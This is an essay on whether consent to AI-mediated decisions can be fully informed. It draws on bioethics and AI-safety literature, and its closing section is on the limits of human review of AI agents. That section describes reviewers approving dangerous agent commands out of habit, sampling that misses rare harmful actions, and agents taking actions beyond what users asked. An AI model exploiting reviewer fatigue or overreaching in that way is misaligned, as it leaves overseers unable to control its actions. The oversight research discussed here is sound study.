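# Whether consent to AI-mediated decisions can be fully informed, and how much understanding is enough

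## Informed consent and the ways AI enters a decision

Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary authorisation of an act, given with adequate understanding of it. The idea developed in medicine and medical research, where it governs surgery and drug trials, and a less demanding version is now used when people install software or apply for credit. Artificial intelligence makes it harder to say what a person has agreed to. A hospital may base a diagnosis on a model whose reasoning neither the doctor nor the patient can follow. A bank may use a statistical system to rank loan applicants. A software agent may ask its user to approve a step that she cannot check. In each case someone consents, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much she must understand for her consent to be valid.

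For most of its history, medicine did not require informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes Hippocratic advice to "conceal most things from the patient". The modern requirement begins with the Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for their experiments on prisoners. It made voluntary consent essential and required that subjects know and comprehend enough to reach "an understanding and enlightened decision". *Machine Learning Applications in Healthcare and the Role of Informed Consent* dates the phrase "informed consent" to 1957, the year of *Salgo*, a Californian malpractice case in which the court spoke of a "full disclosure of facts". The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, its code for research on human beings, in 1964. Two years later, American drug regulators drew on it and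 the Nuremberg Code to write their own definition of consent. The Nuremberg Code's demand for enough knowledge has never been fully reconciled with the *Salgo* court's demand for full disclosure.

### The elements of consent

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence, and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, remark that there may be more agreement on this list than on anything else in the literature, but they think it is a poor definition of informed consent.

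Disclosure means telling a person what the act involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. The law emphasizes this element of consent most, but Faden and Beauchamp deny that consent requires it. They see disclosure only as a means to understanding, so a surgeon who undergoes an operation she has performed a hundred times can give excellent consent without being told anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this view. A form that covers every serious risk may be too long for anyone to take in, and if only understanding mattered, doctors should leave some serious risks off it. Most people reject that conclusion, which suggests that disclosure also matters because it makes the doctor answerable for what she knew and said.

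Informed consent requires a person to understand what she is agreeing to and what may result. People often lack this understanding even after a clear explanation. Volunteers in drug trials, for example, overestimate how much they might benefit, and many do not realize that they might receive a placebo. Legal standards differ on which facts a person needs to understand.

Consent is voluntary only if others do not control it. The clearest case of such control is coercion, which most philosophers define as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. Cases are harder when there is no threat but the person lacks decent alternatives, as when a poor man joins a risky trial because it is his only way to get a life-saving drug. Some say his consent is involuntary. But a rich woman who must take an unpleasant drug or die also lacks a decent alternative, and nobody thinks her doctor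 acts wrongly in giving it to her. One reply is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly narrows a person's options, as a robber's offer does.

Competence is the ability to perform a task, and Faden and Beauchamp insist that it be judged for a specific task. Someone may be able to weigh a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, or be able to decide this month but not last month. Competence comes in degrees, but institutions use it to determine who decides for themselves and who has someone else decide for them, so they need a cut-off.

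People most often leave out the last element, authorisation. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) reports a 1982 Louis Harris and Associates survey in which only 26 percent of American physicians mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when asked what "informed consent" meant to them. Most seem to have thought it meant explaining things to the patient. A patient who goes along with a plan in deference to her doctor has assented to it without authorising it. A person who authorises an act uses her own right to give someone else permission to proceed, and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. Her authorisation can cover a single procedure or anything within certain guidelines.

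### What consent changes

Cutting into someone's body, taking her car or going through her bank records normally wrongs her, but the same act need not wrong her if she consents. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) compares this change to the difference between an invader and a guest, and the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has called consent's power to bring it about a kind of moral magic.

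A person's rights place duties on other people, and Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes consent as releasing people from those duties. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, define valid consent in these terms, holding that an act is valid consent to something if and only if, by performing it, the person waives her right against that thing. The waiver usually covers only a particular act by a particular person. A patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not agreed to let anyone else draw it, or to let the doctor hug her.

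Consent does not make an act good. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines a man who, with permission, borrows a friend's car for an unimportant trip and leaves the friend's family stranded for days. The borrower violates none of his friend's rights over the car, but he may still be acting wrongly.

Consent waives a right, so it is needed only when an act would otherwise infringe one. A doctor, for example, needs no permission to ask a patient how she feels. It is often unclear whether a person has any right that a professional not consult an AI, and therefore unclear what her consent would waive.

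### Ideal, valid, and known to be valid

Arguments over whether a person's consent was "really" informed tend to confuse three questions: whether it was ideal, whether it was valid, and what evidence there was that it was valid. Ideal consent would be fully informed, meaning that the person would understand every fact that bears on her choice. Valid consent is good enough to make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong her. The other party may or may not be in a position to know whether her consent is valid.

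No one who consents is fully informed. Millum and Bromwich point out that a vaccine trial exists to discover facts about the vaccine that no one yet knows, and people still seem able to give valid consent to join one. A sceptic who argues that someone's consent was invalid because she did not know everything must therefore also assume that valid consent requires full information. Beauchamp and Faden reject that assumption. They argue that no one could meet a standard of complete understanding, and that if a signed form were enough, everyone would qualify and the term "informed consent" would lose its moral significance. Their own standard is *substantial* understanding and a *substantial* absence of control by others, which many patients achieve.

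A person who obtains consent may not know whether it is valid. Millum and Bromwich describe a patient, Vincent, who agrees to have a needle put into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin needle used for an ordinary blood test, but the biopsy needle is far wider, and he would have refused had he known. The consent form describes it accurately and the doctor has offered to show him the equipment, but he is squeamish and looks away. If the doctor had no reason to suspect his mistake, she plausibly did nothing wrong by going ahead. Whether his consent was valid is a separate question, which she could not have answered from his signature.

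How much this gap matters depends on what consent is. In *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape* (2016), Ferzan treats consent as an inner choice. She holds that morality requires only a private decision to allow sexual contact, and that words are just evidence of that decision. She handles mistakes by separating wrongdoing from blame. A driver who accidentally runs someone over has done wrong without being culpable, while a would-be killer who shoots a corpse is culpable though he has killed no one. Similarly, someone who acts on a convincing yes may do wrong without deserving blame if the other person had not decided to allow the contact.

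Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, finds this unsatisfactory. She imagines a world in which an act is permissible whenever the person affected truly desires it. Arnold asks Beth to perform an optional operation on him. If it turns out that he didn't want it, all things considered, Beth has seriously wronged him and may owe him compensation. A conscientious Beth will therefore decline, even though Arnold may want the operation very much. Bolinger argues that consent exists partly to relieve people like Beth of this risk, and that it can do so only if they can observe it, so outward communication must ordinarily be enough.

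Bolinger's argument is good, but it does not make uninformed consent valid. She expressly sets aside consent that fails because of coercion or a lack of information, and those are the failures at issue with AI. A doctor who has doubts about Vincent can ask him to describe the needle, but a company with a million users has a million recorded clicks, which look the same whether or not the users understood anything.

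### Authorisation and compliance

Institutions deal with this by making rules about things they can observe. Faden and Beauchamp conclude that "informed consent" has two meanings. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises an act with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The second is compliance, an approval that satisfies the institution's rules, such as a minimum age, a witness or a day's wait before the procedure. Lawyers often call compliant consent "valid", which makes it easy to confuse with consent that makes an act permissible.

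Autonomous authorisation and legally valid consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp describe Carol, a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her injured twin after long talks with the transplant team. She understands what she is doing, but the age of consent for surgery in her state is twenty-one, so her authorisation is autonomous but has no legal effect. The reverse can happen under a North Carolina statute, which treats a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even when the actual patient did not.

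Faden and Beauchamp accept that consent rules will be imperfect, because rules must be fair to the professionals who follow them and not too burdensome to apply, and no rule will track every patient's state of mind. They still place the burden of proof on anyone who defends rules that stray far from the model of autonomous authorisation. They consider one set of rules better than another, other things being equal, if it yields more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them on technicalities, and lets through fewer approvals that were never autonomous. Software licences do badly by this measure, because ticking the box is almost purely an act of compliance and filters out almost nobody who has failed to understand.

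### How AI comes into it

AI enters decisions in four ways. It may *decide about* a person, with its output determining what happens to her. It may *advise* a professional, who then decides. It may *act for* a user who has given it a task. Or it may *supply the information* a person uses to decide for herself, as when a patient asks a chatbot to compare two operations. These roles can overlap. When a doctor reads a model's risk estimate to a patient, the model is both advising the doctor and supplying information to the patient.

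A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which a person must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. This is the norm in medicine. *Machine Learning Applications in Healthcare* notes an exception, IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease and was the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the American Food and Drug Administration. The person who reviews the output need not be the person the decision affects. Three cases show how these roles can be divided.

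Suppose a diagnostic model marks a shadow on a woman's scan as a probable tumour. Her doctor reviews the output and can reject it, but finds the model persuasive and recommends a biopsy. The woman can refuse the biopsy, but she consents. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, distinguishes three issues in "consent for medical AI": whether the patient validly consents to the procedure, whether the AI's part in the recommendation is material to her decision, and whether the hospital may lawfully process her data. The woman's consent to the biopsy does not settle the second or third issue.

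People disagree about whether a patient may refuse an AI model while still accepting the doctor's care. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes focus groups in which patient advocates and ethicists wanted doctors to tell patients about AI, while physicians feared that this would overwhelm patients. One bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon should also seek permission for each type of suture. A diagnostic model may determine which operation a patient hears about, whereas a suture helps to carry out an operation she has already accepted, so the comparison has only some force, even though few people think that patients should choose the thread. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) takes the middle position that doctors should respect a refusal of AI where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Some countries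 already have rules on what doctors must tell patients.

**The loan applicant.** A man asks a bank for a loan. The bank obtains his credit report, a system turns it into a score, and the score determines the outcome. Singh observes that banks obtain such reports only with the applicant's consent, so his consent covers access to his record and, if the form says so, the scoring, but not the outcome. A bank that turns him down normally takes nothing he had a right to, so he has nothing to waive, though he may have other complaints, such as that the score was wrong or discriminatory. The bank can refuse him, and a loan officer can refuse to follow the score if the bank has one review it. The applicant can refuse to be scored only by giving up the application, and if every lender in reach scores its applicants, he has to give up borrowing altogether. Singh counts this among the main pitfalls of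 consent in computing: one side has the power and the information, and the other has no practical choice but to agree.

**The user and her agent.** An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as paying a bill or deleting files. A woman tells one to arrange a trip. Before it pays for the flight, it shows her a short message and waits for her approval. Unlike the patient and the applicant, she is both the person who consents and the human in the loop. She can approve only this payment, or press a button that allows all future payments. She can also refuse, or stop the agent. If the agent reads her colleagues' messages to find a free date, they may have no chance to refuse or stop it, and her approval does not waive their rights.

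Singh wants agents to obtain valid consent from their users and also to grant consent to one another on their users' behalf. The second would make a user's authorisation even broader, since she might never see the particular terms her agent accepted. It also fits poorly with Faden and Beauchamp's idea of authorisation, in which the party who receives permission takes on responsibility for proceeding. A doctor can take on that responsibility, but if a software agent cannot, it has to fall on the company that runs the agent or stay with the user, whose only account of what she is approving is the message the agent wrote.

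## Why no consent is fully informed

Even a patient with a careful doctor and a free afternoon consents without knowing everything that bears on her choice. The argument that nobody could do better goes like this:

1. Consent is fully informed only if the person grasps every fact that bears on her choice.
2. The facts that bear on a choice have no natural end.
3. A person's time and attention do have an end.
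4. So nobody's consent is fully informed.
5. Since a person can consider only some of the facts, someone must select them, and the selection shapes her choice.

The opening premise is only a definition, and it is harmless unless someone mistakes it for an account of valid consent, as people often do. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) describes a "formulaic agreement" that consent makes an act legitimate only if it is "fully" informed and free. She thinks this formula ignores what people can actually manage, and her work gives the best reasons for believing that there are always more facts to know.

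### Consent under a description

In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill points out that consent, like belief and hope, is a *propositional attitude*, an attitude towards a statement that things are or will be a certain way. A patient therefore consents to an operation under some description, such as "we will remove your appendix", and never to all its features at once. Any description leaves things out. Someone could always add the length of the incision, the name of the anaesthetist, or the ward's infection rate last winter. Since descriptions can be expanded endlessly, O'Neill concludes that attempts to make consent perfectly specific are bound to fail.

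Not all of the endless facts about a treatment are relevant to a patient's decision. Most patients, for example, do not care who the anaesthetist is. But relevance varies from person to person, and a doctor cannot always guess which details a patient would care about. Slight numbness in one fingertip is trivial for most people but ruinous for a violinist. The effects on a patient's life can also be relevant, since a week in bed matters more to a woman who may lose her job over it. Even if the relevant facts are finite, the argument holds as long as there are more of them than a person can take in.

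Consent is also *opaque*, meaning that a person can accept one description of something and miss what follows from it. She may consent to A without consenting to B because she has not noticed that A entails B, or does not know that A causes B. On O'Neill's account, someone who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news.

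O'Neill's main example comes from Alder Hey Hospital in Britain, where some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill holds that the parents were right as a point of logic. They were right, but for a simpler reason than opacity. Consent to a general description need not cover every specific act that fits it, so permission to remove tissue does not entail permission to remove a heart, just as permission to borrow some books does not entail permission to borrow the whole library.

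O'Neill infers from this that people consent to rather little, so consent can justify rather little. She rejects the usual reply that people tacitly consent to whatever they do not oppose. Someone who doesn't object may not have noticed what was happening, or may have been afraid to speak, so counting silence as consent would greatly overstate how much people consent to. Her argument seems right about silence but is less convincing when someone has said yes. A woman who lends her car for a week permits some wear on its tyres, whether or not she thought about them.

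*Advance research directives* describes a view that consenting is a declarative speech act, like resigning from a job, in which the words themselves change what people may do. Supporters of this view reject the idea of consent as the solitary act of a maximally informed person. Their view makes it possible to separate whether consent is valid from how much the person understands. If they are right, a person can permit more than she had in mind. Opacity would then show that her understanding is always partial, but would leave open how far her permission extends.

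### Limited attention

People's limited attention is the least disputed part of the argument. O'Neill writes that people remain "finite, ignorant and vulnerable agents", and she does not blame poor scientific education or scientists who explain badly. People with a high level of scientific training struggle too. The decisions people face have become more numerous and more complex, and the regulations meant to protect them add more fine print. Illness makes this worse, because consent procedures seem to call for an ideally rational patient, and people are often least rational when they are sick.

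*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, traces one problem with informed consent to its origin. The practice developed in medicine and research because most people could not understand these fields without an explanation. The technical difficulty that makes the explanation necessary also limits how well it can work.

In practice, people often understand less than they could. The drug-trial volunteers who do not realise that they may receive a placebo have at least had someone explain the trial to them, but many online users get no such explanation. Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi (2021), in *AI, big data, and the future of consent*, point out that people become less likely to read click-through agreements as the agreements multiply, and that understanding a data policy often takes advanced legal or technical knowledge.

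Face-to-face consent can fail because a patient lacks a single piece of information, far less than a data policy contains. *From pain gaslighting to gender biases in women's accounts of hysteroscopy* analyses forum posts by women who had undergone hysteroscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the womb. One woman wrote that staff had told her it would be like a smear test, but she found it long and invasive and fainted afterwards. Another later learned of an alternative that nobody had discussed with her, and thought she would have preferred it. The posts cannot establish how common such cases are, since women with bad experiences have more reason to write them.

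### Who selects the facts

A doctor with five minutes to describe a procedure has to choose her words, and any description, such as "like a smear", will make some features vivid and leave others out. Even true statements do this. Suppose that screening reduces deaths from a certain cancer from five to four in every thousand women. Whoever writes the invitation could tell women that screening cuts their risk of dying from the cancer by a fifth, or that for 999 women in every thousand it makes no difference to whether they die of it. Both statements are accurate, but they would probably lead different numbers of women to book an appointment.

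*To Consent or Not to Consent to Screening, That Is the Question*, which takes Norway as its case, treats framing effects of this kind as a threat to consent. It also discusses default bias, the tendency to accept whatever happens if one does nothing. The health authorities who choose which facts to present also want high attendance, and the paper argues that this interest strengthens both biases.

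O'Neill would let patients choose part of what they are told. She wants them to receive a limited amount of accurate information first, with easy ways to get more through a fuller leaflet and then a conversation. A patient who stops early has judged that she knows enough, so nobody has deceived her. This is better than a thirty-page form or relying entirely on the doctor's guess about what she wants to know. But someone else still has to decide what goes in the short leaflet. If a woman has had several smear tests and is told that a procedure is like one, she has no reason to ask for the longer leaflet. O'Neill's insistence on accuracy would rule out that comparison, but not either of the screening invitations.

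### What no explanation can supply

Some facts cannot be explained to a person, however much time there is. She may be unable to learn from any leaflet what an experience will be like for her. The experience may also change what she cares about, so that afterwards her wishes differ from those she had when she signed the consent form. Philosophers call such experiences *transformative*, and becoming a parent is a standard example. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* applies the idea to treatment with drugs that alter a patient's consciousness.

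This problem differs from the one in the hysteroscopy posts, where an honest warning about pain would have served the woman who fainted. Staff can tell a first-time psychedelic patient how other patients fared and how often they were frightened, but she will still lack something she might badly want to know.

A patient can validly consent to psychedelic treatment without knowing what it will be like, just as people can validly agree to a first general anaesthetic or a first marriage. Her consent can be valid because it is limited to who may give her which drug and for how many hours, which she can know beforehand. The change in her values is harder to deal with, because the treatment partly shapes the later self who might complain about it or be grateful for it.

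One might try to keep the ideal of fully informed consent by applying it to an imagined version of the person instead of the actual one. According to *full-information theories* in ethics, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. A doctor, or an AI system with a lot of data about her, could then try to work out what she would choose if fully informed, even though she never will be.

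Knowing everything relevant to a choice would include knowing what it is like to live each alternative. Someone who knew this about both a life at sea and a life on a farm would have had experiences that no ordinary sailor or farmer has had, so her preferences might suit neither of them. It is not obvious why an actual person choosing between the two lives should defer to those preferences.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raises a similar worry about the whole species in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wished we were. Yampolskiy replies that such improved beings would not be us, and that an AI serving their wishes would conflict with the people now alive. The improved beings might even adopt antinatalism, the view that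 people should not have children, and so cause extinction.

He moves too quickly from "they would want different things" to "they would be different people", and Yudkowsky's proposal changes much more than what people know. What a person would choose with a little more information does carry authority. Vincent would have refused his biopsy if he had known the width of the needle, and he would plainly still have been Vincent. That authority weakens somewhere between knowing one more fact and knowing all of them. Even a correct prediction of what a fully informed person would choose is not her consent, because she has to give consent herself.

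### What AI adds

The problems described so far also apply to ordinary medical consent, such as for an appendectomy. AI adds others, many of which arise because nobody can say in advance what a system will be used for or become. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, contrast AI with medicine, where a patient agrees to a specific procedure with known risks, performed by identifiable people within a definite period. They argue that generative AI, which produces text, images and speech, disrupts all of these limits.

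Pistilli and Trevelin's best example is a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings to narrate audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could also produce hate speech, a political endorsement or financial advice in her voice. They think this undermines the "informed" part of informed consent, because no one could foresee all the possible outputs. But she agreed only to narration, so anyone who produces the endorsement lacks her permission, and her consent to the narration may still have been valid. Her ignorance matters more if the contract says "any use", because then she has agreed to things that neither she nor the company could have listed. Another of their examples, Clearview AI, involves no consent at all, because the company collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites for a facial recognition tool without telling the people in them.

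Inference raises a harder problem because, as Pistilli and Trevelin observe, people cannot foresee what a company will infer from the data they disclose. The American retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls, and in one case sent baby advertisements to a teenager before her father knew she was pregnant. This is the opacity that O'Neill described, since a customer agrees to have her purchases recorded with no idea that the company can use them to learn she is pregnant.

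O'Neill thought it absurd to require specific consent for every later study of anonymised medical data, and held that generic consent should be enough if there were proper safeguards. Her position is sensible for many studies, but it depends on the safeguards keeping up with what analysts can learn from the data. Andreotta and colleagues warn that AI can reveal new kinds of personal information in large datasets. According to *Consent as a compositional act*, medical researchers already often cannot tell whether they have valid consent to reuse archived personal data once the purposes of research have changed.

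Consent is also hard to withdraw or renew after a model has been trained. European data protection law lets people withdraw their consent at any time, but their data's influence remains in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Removing that influence may require retraining the model from scratch, and Pistilli and Trevelin think it very likely that developers are not respecting the right to withdraw. Developers also keep changing their models, and a company that deploys one often has no access to the original dataset, so it may be unable to find the people whose consent it would need to seek again.

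It is odd to say, as Pistilli and Trevelin do, that consent loses validity as the system evolves. Suppose the woman who asked an agent to arrange her trip pressed the button that allows all future payments, and the company replaced the agent's model a month later. If she authorised only the agent as it then was, the new version never had her permission. If she also authorised whatever the company later made of it, her consent is as good or bad as it was on the day she gave it. Her consent has not lost validity in either case, but the button probably did not make clear which of the two she was agreeing to.

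### Can anyone consent to an unpredictable system?

In the magazine article *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, Yampolskiy says of the spread of chatbots that companies are "running an experiment on 8 billion people", and that he doesn't think any of those people consented to it. His technical writing supplies premises for the stronger claim that nobody *could* consent.

Yampolskiy defines *unexplainability* as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of such decisions. In the interview, he says that an accurate explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would be the model itself. *Unpredictability* means that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take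 to achieve its goals, even if they know the goals. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, says that neither people nor the AI can explain why a present system produces a particular output. If valid consent to a system requires knowing why it acts and what it will do, then nobody can validly consent to such a system.

He offers a proof by contradiction that a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the system, which by definition nobody is.

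The proof shows at most that no one can predict *every* decision by thinking alone. Someone might still predict many of them, or predict the result without the steps, as a good tax lawyer's client can predict a smaller bill without knowing how the lawyer will achieve it. She might also run a copy of the system and watch what it does. Yampolskiy himself allows that statistical predictions about an unpredictable system can beat chance.

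That concession matters because consent to risk usually rests on statistics. A patient starting chemotherapy can find out how often tumours like hers shrink, but not whether hers will. Consent does not normally require a complete explanation either. Andreotta and colleagues say that requiring a full understanding of an algorithm's inner workings would be too demanding, and they compare it with requiring a patient to know how the heart functions before heart surgery.

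Yampolskiy's own paper quotes a writer who expects future programs to be "at least as opaque to us as we are to each other". Yet people still go into business together and perform surgery on each other. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* notes that people seem able to give informed consent in other settings where they cannot know what they are agreeing to. So an AI system's failure to meet Yampolskiy's standards of explanation and prediction does not make consent impossible.

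The comparison with medicine fails for an AI system far more capable than people, acting in conditions that nobody has tested. A vaccine trial normally follows earlier tests, starts with a limited number of people and is monitored for harm. The woman with a shadow on her scan can have something comparable if researchers have measured the diagnostic model's error rate and the hospital uses the version they measured. The more capable system would have no such record, and Yampolskiy says that the limits on prediction are most pronounced in such cases. Someone who agreed to be exposed to it would not know even roughly how large the risk was. Perhaps they could still accept it for themselves, as explorers have accepted the risks of sailing into unmapped waters.

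A user who accepts the risk of a very powerful AI system cannot accept it for her neighbours. Nobody asked the world's eight billion people, most of them have no practical way to refuse, and better information would not change this. O'Neill observes that public policies have to be uniform across a population, so no government can adjust water purity or quarantine to each person's choice. If such policies are justified, something other than everyone's consent must justify them. The same may be true of a decision to release a very powerful AI system. In that case, the lack of universal consent does not settle whether the release is wrong, but the company cannot use its users' agreement to justify the risk to everyone else. Yampolskiy's complaint is stronger as an objection to imposing a risk on people without asking them than as an objection about how much they understand.

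### An ideal that nobody reaches

Someone might accept that full information is out of reach and still treat it as the ideal. Translators get better by aiming for a perfect translation, even though no translation is perfect. Similarly, the ideal of full information can help a doctor notice what is missing from a patient's understanding. If Vincent's doctor had asked herself what he still didn't understand about the biopsy, she might have thought to mention the size of the needle.

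This reply works only if getting closer to the ideal makes consent better, and often it doesn't. O'Neill argues that excessive or technical detail eventually overtaxes even the most energetic person, so more specific consent is not always better. Long forms may reassure administrators because they protect against litigation, but may also lead patients and doctors to treat consent as ticking boxes. *Consent in organ transplantation* cites Jessica Berg and colleagues' view that disclosing all the facts does not necessarily improve communication. These are mostly arguments rather than measurements, and the length at which a form starts to do harm must vary with the reader and the subject.

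Disclosing more facts can leave a patient understanding fewer of the ones that matter. Suppose a patient can absorb ten facts about an operation, and five facts matter greatly to her. If the consent form lists ten facts, including those five, she learns all five. If the hospital expands the form to fifty facts and she absorbs ten at random, she learns on average only one of the five.

A defender of the ideal can fairly answer that the goal was always full *understanding*, and that the longer form moved the patient away from it. But the ideal requires every relevant fact, so by itself it gives the hospital no way to choose which facts to leave out of the shorter form. For that the hospital needs a view about which facts matter most, and the answer may differ between patients. *Consent as a compositional act* reports that Manson and O'Neill object to uniform requirements for this reason, since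 some people do not want to be burdened with detail and others need a deeper understanding.

European data protection law shows the same tension. It requires consent to be specific, and a company with several purposes for someone's data must get her consent to each. These requirements bring her agreement closer to what the company will actually do, but each further request also gives her another thing to click through. Andreotta and colleagues argue that more detailed terms and more boxes may secure express consent while making it harder to say whether that consent is informed.

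If valid consent required complete information, nobody would ever have given it. Every operation would be something like an assault, and even taking clothes to the cleaners, which O'Neill counts as an everyday case of informed consent, would fail the test. It is far more plausible that many patients have validly consented than that surgeons have wronged them all, so valid consent cannot require complete information. A critic of a diagnostic model therefore has to say what the patient needed to know about it but didn't. Some gaps are still plainly too large for consent to be valid. *Contentment is not consent* reports Dougherty's view that valid consent is impossible between a patient and a medic who share no language, however much goodwill there is on both sides.

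## Why no human review is complete

Some defenders of medical AI argue that patients can give informed consent even when a diagnostic model is opaque to them, because it may be enough that their doctor can check it. Patients already consent to anaesthesia, probably without understanding its chemistry. The doctor reads the scan after the model has analysed it and makes the final decision, so the patient consents on the advice of someone who can judge what the model found.

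This is a good reply in the case of the woman with a shadow on her scan. Her radiologist does not need to know how the model reached its answer, because she can look at the same scan and form her own opinion. Her opinion is an independent check, meaning evidence about the model that the model does not supply or shape. The reply is weaker if the model predicts, from thousands of old records, that the patient has a one in five chance of complications. The doctor can pass the number on and mention that it seems high, but if the patient asks why it isn't one in ten, the doctor may have no answer, in which case her review adds less than the patient probably assumes.

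### The ideal reviewer

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes an ideal of review that closely resembles fully informed consent. The paper addresses AI systems whose work people can no longer judge unaided, and compares the problem to rating a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. It proposes *amplified oversight*, which aims for feedback on an output that is as good as a person could give if she had "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision" and understood all the system's reasons for producing it.

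Shah and colleagues want feedback on a system's outputs to be as good as that of an imaginary person with unlimited ability to reflect, however people manage to obtain it. They apply this ideal to one output at a time. It is a reduced version of a broader ideal, in which the overseer knows everything the system "knew" and always endorses its outputs correctly. Even the reduced version may be unachievable, because some of a system's reasons may be statistical patterns that nobody can put into words.

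Human reviewers lack the time and ability that a complete review requires. A reviewer who checks many outputs quickly tends to start approving them by habit. If she checks each one thoroughly instead, and the system is better at the task than she is, she will need help from AI, so her check will depend partly on the same kind of technology she is supposed to be checking.

### Two thousand actions a day

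Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, such as sending messages, editing files and making payments. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs about 16.7 hours, or two working days, for every day the agent runs.

She could instead review a random 5 percent, or 100 actions, which would take her 50 minutes. But if the agent takes one bad action that day, her sample has only a 5 percent chance of including it. If it takes twenty, she has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one (one minus 0.95 to the twentieth power), though on average she sees only one of the twenty. A sample with no bad actions is not very reassuring either, because she would have a 5 percent chance of drawing one even if the agent had taken 57 bad actions that day.

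After a month of sampling, a reviewer will have looked at a couple of thousand of an agent's actions, which is enough to estimate how often it makes ordinary mistakes. But sampling is likely to miss a rare, serious mistake, such as a single deletion that ruins somebody's business.

A better plan might be to review only the risky actions. At 2,000 actions a day, software will probably have to decide which ones are risky, and it can ask for review too often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends its human reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and clicks "approve" without reading, so the second program requests more oversight but produces a worse outcome. This comparison comes from a mathematical model in which attention is a limited budget, not from observing real reviewers,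 though other researchers have observed them.

### Approval by habit

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, was a problem long before there were AI agents. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car, in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. Uber expected her to hover her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, because touching either would switch the system off. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified them, and it warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as fast as a person can react. She had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. That was careless, but few people could stay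 alert for long in a job that almost never gives them anything to do.

The makers of software agents can count approvals, so there are now much better figures on this. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. We can conclude little from this figure alone, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of the commands if 97 percent were harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they clearly read some of what it shows them, though rejecting a plan one dislikes is easier than spotting a dangerous command.

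Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

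The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

These numbers call for caution, partly because Anthropic published them when announcing that it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people protecting their own files might check more carefully. The 89 percent is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not report in the announcement how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, and a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent. But low stakes do not easily explain why the testers got worse as sessions went on, since the stakes never changed. The decline looks like habit, unless the testers who reached fifty requests were careless from the start.

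If the woman sampling 100 of her agent's 2,000 actions recognised bad ones only at the testers' overall rate, her chance of catching at least one of the twenty bad actions would fall from 64 percent to about 13 percent. She would probably do better than the testers, because her only task is to look for bad actions.

People can also do well when there is less to review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and some set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Those who reviewed each action blocked about 20 percentage points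 more of the overreach than those who set rules, and they appear to have done at least as well as the automated reviewer. They had few enough decisions to think about each one, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave them a reason to keep checking.

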